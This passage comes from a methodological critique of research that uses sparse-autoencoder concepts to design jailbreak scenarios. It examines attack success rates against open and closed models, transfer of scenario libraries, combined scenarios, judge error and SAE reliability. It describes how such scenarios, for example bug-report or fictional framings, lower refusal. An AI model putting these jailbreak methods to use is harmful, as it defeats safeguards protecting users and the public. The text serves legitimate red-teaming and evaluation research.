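Peng and colleagues tried libraries of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 scenarios, chose the size with the highest mean ASR on GuidedBench and HarmBench, and reported the ASR on those same benchmarks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to this kind of reporting because a result from the best setting doesn't show how typical that result is.

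Choosing the best of five library sizes also introduces an upward bias. If all five sizes were equally good and chance moved each measured mean independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five would look about 1.2 points too good on average. The original attacks had no library size to choose, so this bias inflates the gain over them. The control had the same choice of sizes, so most of the bias should cancel in that comparison. The bias is probably small anyway for Llama and Ministral, whose ASR hardly changed with library size.

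In a follow-up, the researchers chose the size on different data, the first 50 unsafe requests from XSTest, a test set designed mainly to detect excessive refusal. They then tested the chosen libraries, unchanged, on the first 50 requests of GuidedBench. Mean ASR was 92.67% for attribution, 92.00% for behavioural search and 86.00% for the control.

This removes the bias from choosing the library size on the test data. The test isn't fully fresh, though, because Peng and colleagues had already used those 50 GuidedBench requests in earlier experiments. It is also small. If each of the six attacks was run once per request, each figure would cover 300 answers, and attribution's lead would be two answers over behavioural search and 20 over the control.

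The uncertainty in the 20-answer difference depends on how similar the answers to the same request are. If all 300 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and the gap of 6.67 points would be hard to attribute to chance. If the six attacks always succeeded or failed together on a request, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 6.1 points, nearly as large as the gap. The actual standard error must be between these two values, and a paired comparison would probably reduce it.

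### Transfer to closed models

Peng and colleagues also tried the scenarios on GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They couldn't run attribution on these models because it requires access to the activations, so they used the libraries from the open models. The table gives the ASR for two attacks.

| Target and attack | No added scenarios | Control | Qwen's library | Llama's library | Ministral's library |
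|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, PAIR | 21.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5, Tree-Attack | 14.0% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, PAIR | 75.5% | 68.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Tree-Attack | 62.5% | 35.5% | 74.0% | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, PAIR | 74.5% | 66.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Tree-Attack | 64.0% | 54.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 56.5% |

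ASR rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons with the original attack. It rose in all six on Claude and five of six on Gemini, but in only two of six on GPT-5, both with Ministral's library. If each figure covers 200 requests, a change of less than about 8 points could easily be chance, and many of the 18 changes are smaller than that. The rise from 21.5% to 49.0% on GPT-5 is far too large to be chance.

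All three companies have since released stronger models, so these rates show that scenarios could transfer between models at the time, but not how well they would work now.

The control did much worse here than on the open models, lowering ASR in all six rows. The attribution scenarios beat it in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 17 points on average. At first sight, this is much stronger evidence for attribution than the 3-point margin on the open models.

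But the two kinds of scenario also differ in how familiar they are. The researchers asked Gemini for a wide range of jailbreak strategies and named several familiar ones, such as roleplay. Attribution led to odder and more specific scenarios, such as bug reports and filters for a database. Developers have probably trained their models against the familiar strategies, so unusual scenarios might do better even if their source concepts had no effect on refusal.

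Jailbreaks can also make a model more cautious. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models with 11 attacks and found that the attacks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Yet three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. One explanation they suggest is that these models refuse because of the familiar form of a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

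Scenarios from neutral concepts would be a fairer control, since they should be about as unusual and specific as those from the top-ranked concepts. Peng and colleagues report results for them only on the open models.

The transfer results are also in slight tension with another of the paper's conclusions, that testers should tailor scenarios to each model. On GPT-5, the best library came from Ministral, the easiest open model to attack. Swapping libraries among Qwen, Llama and Ministral would show whether each model is most vulnerable to its own scenarios, but the paper doesn't report this test.

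### Combined scenarios

Peng and colleagues also tested whether concepts that reinforce each other, according to the interaction scores, make stronger scenarios together. They merged pairs of scenarios with negative interaction scores, ten combinations per model. They compared these with three alternatives:

- the scenario from whichever concept in each pair lowers refusal more,
- pairs chosen by the sum of their two attribution scores,
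- random pairs.

All pools went through the same check that the scenarios made sense together. The researchers recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that had succeeded by each turn, for two attacks, PAIR and Crescendo. On the first turn, the pairs chosen by interaction had the highest ASR in all six combinations of model and attack, ahead of the best alternative by 2.5 to 5.6 points. Averaged over all turns, they led in five of the six. The exception was PAIR on Qwen, where single scenarios overtook them after the first turn.

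If the interaction scores were meaningless, a given one of four equally good methods would come first in all six cases about once in 4,096 tries. But the two attacks used the same combinations, so it is safer to count only three cases, one per model. The chance is then one in 64, which is still decent evidence.

The comparison with random and additive pairs is especially useful because all its scenarios come from the same kind of search. A general benefit of combining two scenarios can't explain the lead. The paper gives no error bars for this or the other results.

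Peng and colleagues report separate results for the two Llama pairs whose steering strengths they had varied. Merging two code scenarios raised PAIR's success on the first turn by 28 points over the better of the two alone. Merging fictional dialogue with course material raised success within two turns by 8 points. The 28-point gain can't be typical, because the average lead was only 2.5 to 5.6 points.

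By the end of the attack, the two combinations were only 2.0 and 1.5 points ahead. On closed models, the code combination reached an ASR of 36% on GPT-5 and 14% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the fictional combination reached 24% and 2%. There are no results for the separate scenarios on those models, so we can't tell whether combining them helped.

### Ceilings, repeated attempts and judges

The shrinking leads on Llama are an example of a ceiling effect. When nearly every attack succeeds, a better scenario can't raise ASR by much. A scenario that multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 would raise an ASR of 50% to 73%, but an ASR of 95% only to 98%. The 0.5-point advantage on Ministral is therefore compatible with attribution having either a useful effect or no effect.

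Repeated attempts push ASR towards the ceiling. An attack usually counts as successful if any of its attempts works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If one scenario succeeds 30% of the time per attempt and another 40%, they differ by 10 points after one attempt but only 2.2 points after ten independent attempts (97.2% and 99.4%). Real attackers adapt to earlier replies, so their attempts aren't independent, but first-turn results still show differences that may not be visible in the final ASR.

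The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge labels 5% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance that at least one of ten harmless answers is wrongly counted as a success is 40%.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured ASR. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into low-resource languages on three models. The attack's ASR was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes on one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

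Peng and colleagues don't name the judge behind their ASR figures. This matters because the creators of GuidedBench got very different numbers with their own evaluator. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, list the specific points that a useful answer to each harmful question would contain, and score an answer by the share of those points it includes. Both papers attacked Llama-3.1-8B with these methods:

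| Attack | ASR in Peng and colleagues, no added scenarios | Score in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82.7% | 15.2% |
| Tree-Attack | 84.5% | 6.6% |
| DeepInception | 33.3% | 13.4% |

Part of the difference comes from partial credit, since an answer with half the points counts as half a success, and the attack settings differ too. But the order of the attacks also changes, with DeepInception far behind Tree-Attack in one column and ahead of it in the other. A different judge might also change which scenarios look best.

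Judging errors could make the measured success rate too high or too low. Huang and colleagues found that when an answer only rephrased the request, the HarmBench classifier counted it as a success 64% of the time, compared with 5% for their own evaluator. They also found that other judges missed harmful content when a story surrounded it with irrelevant detail.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. They would do better on all answers, because the sample includes only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals. Still, flagged answers produce a high attack success rate.

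A judge's errors would matter less if they were the same for every group of scenarios, but they might not be. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how errors enter the result when each request gets one answer:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two groups of scenarios both have a true rate of 60%, and the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in each. If it wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers in one group and 18% in the other, the measured ASRs are 61.0% and 64.2%. This 3.2-point gap equals the advantage of the best concepts over neutral ones, even though the two groups are equally effective.

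This could happen if the top concepts lead to more answers in the form of code or lists, and the judge tends to rate such answers as more compliant. Having people label a few hundred answers from each group, without knowing which group each answer came from, would show whether this is the explanation.

### The fit between scenario and request

A scenario can also succeed because it suits the request. A bug report is probably a natural setting for a request about malware but a strange one for a request about hate speech. Scores also depend heavily on the mix of topics in a benchmark. In Huang and colleagues' tests, PAIR's average score over five models was 37% for requests about illegal ways to make money and 3.5% for requests about terrorism.

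Peng and colleagues deal with fit by comparing averages over many requests. Averaging evens out chance differences between individual matches, but it can't remove a systematic difference between libraries. The attacker model chooses from each library separately, so it would find better matches in a library with more versatile scenarios. That library could have a higher ASR even if its scenarios had no special effect on refusal.

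A poor match between scenario and request may also explain why PAIR's ASR on Qwen fell when the researchers added scenarios, from 49.3% to 44.7% on GuidedBench and from 48.0% to 44.7% on HarmBench. They suggest that PAIR follows a single line of attack and sometimes ends up with an unsuitable scenario. Tree-Attack explores several lines at once, and its ASR on Qwen rose by 14.8 points on GuidedBench and 10.8 on HarmBench.

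A better test would pair every scenario with every request rather than leave the choice to the attacker model. Each scenario would then have its own ASR, which researchers could compare directly with the attribution score of its source concept. With 50 scenarios from each of the three parts of the ranking and 200 requests, this would take 30,000 prompts per model. That is about 12 GPU-hours if each prompt takes as much compute as in the behavioural search.

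## How far SAE concepts can be trusted as explanations

Peng and colleagues raised ASR by about 3 points using attribution, and a tester could use that gain without knowing why the scenarios work. A concept explains the gain only if the SAE's dictionary contains it, its label describes it, and adding its direction lowers refusal because of what the concept represents. Researchers have tested SAEs on all three conditions, mostly without scenarios in mind, and the results are mixed.

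### Features that depend on the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the concepts a model really uses, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed, each with 32,768 features, on the same activations from Pythia 160M, a small open model. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

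Two SAEs trained on the same small model with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one SAE. Some of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature matched to it in another SAE seemed to concern single characters inside longer words. So one training run can easily miss a concept that another would find. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and for the TopK design, and Peng and colleagues used large TopK SAEs.

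Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result from 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, and matching used only the decoder direction, which makes a match easier to get.

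The features that rarely reappeared also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. Deleting them from the SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions only a little, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable features. Compared with the labels of stable features, their labels mentioned word fragments much more often (38.9% against 11.3%) and phrases much less often (4.1% against 32.0%).

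By this standard, the top 50 refusal concepts in Peng and colleagues' ranking look about as stable as ordinary features, since 37 of them recurred with a new seed. The comparison is rough because Peng and colleagues matched concepts by their written descriptions, while Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by their directions.

The unstable features as a group covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Each SAE seems to have divided that region up differently, which can change the attribution scores. Suppose that refusal falls by 4 for each unit along the first axis of a plane and doesn't change along the second. An SAE with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives them scores of −4 and 0. An SAE trained from another seed might have features along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), with scores of −3.2 and +2.4. Both dictionaries describe the plane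 equally well, but only the second contains a feature that raises refusal, and the labels would probably differ too.

Someone looking for scenarios that lower refusal should therefore search several SAEs. If a concept has a 30% chance of getting its own feature in any one SAE, the chance that at least one of five independent SAEs has a feature for it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

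Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who ran the test of 1,000 random steering directions, also tested SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. A good SAE should recover those features. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations.

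The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. This is a problem when searching for scenarios nobody has thought of, because the concepts behind them are probably rare in training text. The SAE that Peng and colleagues used for Llama explains about 76% of the variance, but this experiment shows that such a figure guarantees little. The artificial features were independent, while real ones are correlated, so the recovery rates themselves may not hold for real features.

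Real models have no list of true features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues trained deliberately restricted SAEs. In one version, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, using BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK.

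| Decoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The accuracy column shows how well a single feature predicts a property such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. Language models also labeled the features and used those labels to predict where each feature would activate. Their predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the trained one.

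Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. I think that's right for labels and single-feature accuracy, but the soft-frozen SAE is a less random baseline than its name suggests. Take a random starting direction r and any useful direction t at right angles to it. The vector 0.8r + 0.6t has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, but its cosine similarity with t is 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for a random direction in this model. Training can therefore put a lot of information into a "nearly random" decoder. The fully random decoder is the fairer test, and it did clearly worse at causal editing, the measure closest to steering.

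An SAE feature's label can describe a real pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features recurred between seeds, but many still got labels that predicted their activity well.

An SAE with a random decoder would make a good control for Concept2Scenario. Its encoder still learns, so its features would fire on particular texts, and Gemini could still label them and write scenarios. If those scenarios raised ASR as much as the ones from a fully trained SAE, the learned decoder directions would have contributed nothing to the increase.

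### Input features and output features

A label usually describes what activates a feature, while adding the feature to the model tests its effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured what activates a feature separately from its effect, using 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

They started with the 20 words that each feature's decoder direction most promotes. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are on this list:

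input score = (top activating words on the list) / (all top activating words)

The *output score* measures how much more likely the model becomes to write a word from the list when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt, with a correction for the word's rank. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores, those in late layers tended to have high output scores, and few features had both.

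A feature that fires on a word may not steer the model toward that word. One feature at layer 8 fires on "primary" and promotes the same word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strong steering with this feature made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write fluently about hair.

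Peng and colleagues need a feature to work in both roles, so that the scenario's text activates it and its activation lowers refusal. Their search in Llama used layer 27 of 32, and at that depth in Gemma, most features are output features. A scenario based on the activating passages might then activate the feature without describing its effect on refusal, and one based on the promoted words might not activate it at all. Giving Gemini both kinds of evidence helps, but if they conflict, the scenario it writes is a compromise between two different descriptions.

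The scores may overstate the mismatch because the input score compares single words. For example, a feature that promotes "hair" could fire on "her" in "she brushed her", just before the word it predicts. Its input score would be 0, even though a scene in a hairdresser's would probably activate it. Labels based on whole passages can capture this connection.

The output score doesn't measure refusal either. A feature can lower refusal without promoting any of its own words, so the attribution score is the better test of a feature's effect on refusal. However, the attribution score doesn't test whether the feature's label is accurate.

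### Steering with features and with simpler methods

The best-known test of SAE steering is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

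score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into nonsensical text. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Steering with a difference in means scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165.

Arad and colleagues thought much of the gap came from choosing the wrong features. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and discarded features with low output scores.

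| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but a good part of it came before any filtering. Their unfiltered run already scored well above the original, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Filtering then raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features had little effect, while the other methods were scored on every concept. So the last row shows that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but someone who wants to steer towards a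 particular concept may find that its feature was discarded.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels instead. Using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, they matched each SAE feature to the tag that its activity best predicted. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

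Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by output score, but dropping this filter made only a modest difference. Labels based purely on activity described the effects of steering quite well. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, but Jørgensen and Hansen used different features. They kept only the cleanest matches to common topics, such as baseball, and a feature that detects such a topic may well promote it too.

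Their method shows that good labels exist for some features, but it can't supply them for unknown scenarios because someone must tag the texts first.

Selecting features by statistics alone can also miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the top-ranked features weren't the best set for steering, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the target behaviour often worked about as well. One likely reason is that SAEs split a concept among several features. A scenario concept split five ways might show up in an attribution search as five weak features, none near the top.

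#### A refusal feature in Qwen3

None of these benchmarks involves refusal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested refusal directly in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, using two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They looked for features that fired on several tokens of one sample refusal, picked the most effective one, and added its decoder direction to the model's activations at every token except the first. For comparison, they did the same with a random feature.

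| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Refusal feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, unsafe (mixed set) | 41.7% | 66.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, safe (mixed set) | 0.9% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, unsafe (XSTest) | 68.5% | 95.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, safe (XSTest) | 3.2% | 51.6% | 3.1% |

The refusal feature had the effect its label describes, but it also made Qwen3-4B refuse about half of the safe XSTest prompts, many of which are designed to resemble unsafe ones.

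The random feature almost eliminated refusal of unsafe prompts, which He and colleagues take as confirmation that the choice of feature matters. But they counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so incoherent text counted as not refusing. At high strengths, the refusal feature itself also reduced measured refusal of unsafe prompts to nearly zero. In both cases, the models most likely stopped writing coherent text. Some of the answers may have been coherent and harmful, as happened with benign features in Llama, but the refusal rates don't distinguish those answers from incoherent ones.

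A feature's effect on refusal is better evidence of its meaning when the feature raises refusal than when it lowers it, because almost any damage to the model can remove a refusal, but a damaged model rarely produces a well-formed one by accident. The search for scenario concepts covers only features that lower refusal, so it relies on the weaker evidence.

### Discovering concepts or acting on them

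In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update titled *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and found that ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on SAE features. This result and AxBench persuaded many people that SAEs were a poor tool for practical work.

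One reply is that both tests used the SAE for a task where it has no advantage. A probe or a difference in means can use examples of a known concept, while an SAE is most useful when nobody has those examples. AxBench acknowledges that supervised methods require the concept to be known in advance.

Another reply is that SAEs can work well for acting on known concepts if researchers choose the features carefully. The filtered steering results partly support this, as does CC-Delta, which generally defended models against jailbreaks better than steering with raw activations did. So the usefulness of SAEs isn't strictly limited to discovering concepts.

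SAE dictionaries seem well suited to finding scenarios that lower refusal, because a tester can easily check each suggestion by putting requests into the scenario and seeing whether the model answers. Unreliable labels and features that change with the random seed would then matter little. Even a dictionary that suggested ten useless scenarios for every good one would be worth having if the good one was new.

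The first problem with using SAEs as a source of ideas is that a language model can also propose scenarios, without looking inside the target. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, this achieved most of the gain on Llama. The SAE is therefore useful mainly for finding scenarios that the language model wouldn't have suggested.

The second problem, that an SAE can miss concepts the model uses, is worse for anyone who wants assurance that a model is safe. Testing a feature can show that it is a false lead, but it can't reveal which features are missing. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Searching those features can show that a model has a weakness but can't rule one out, because the SAE may have no feature for it.

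Researchers could estimate how much the search misses by testing it on known cases. They might collect 40 scenarios already known to lower a model's refusal rate, run the search without showing Gemini those scenarios, and count how many the search finds. If it found 12, its recall would be 30%. Unknown scenarios are probably harder to find, so this estimate would be too high for them.

Some newer methods translate activations directly into text, without a dictionary. In one common design, a language model receives an activation vector in place of a word and answers questions about it. This could avoid some of the problems with dictionaries, because a tester wouldn't need a single feature to match the answer. The tester could ask what the activations at the end of a prompt represent, with and without a scenario. For example, the answer might be that they represent the request as part of a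 play, or that they still represent it as dangerous. The second answer would help determine whether the scenario hides the harm or blocks refusal.

A tool's fluent description can be wrong in the same way as a feature's label. The tool may produce "this is fiction" from traces of the prompt's wording, even if the concept of fiction has no effect on whether the model answers. Its description is therefore evidence only that a concept accompanies the drop in refusal.
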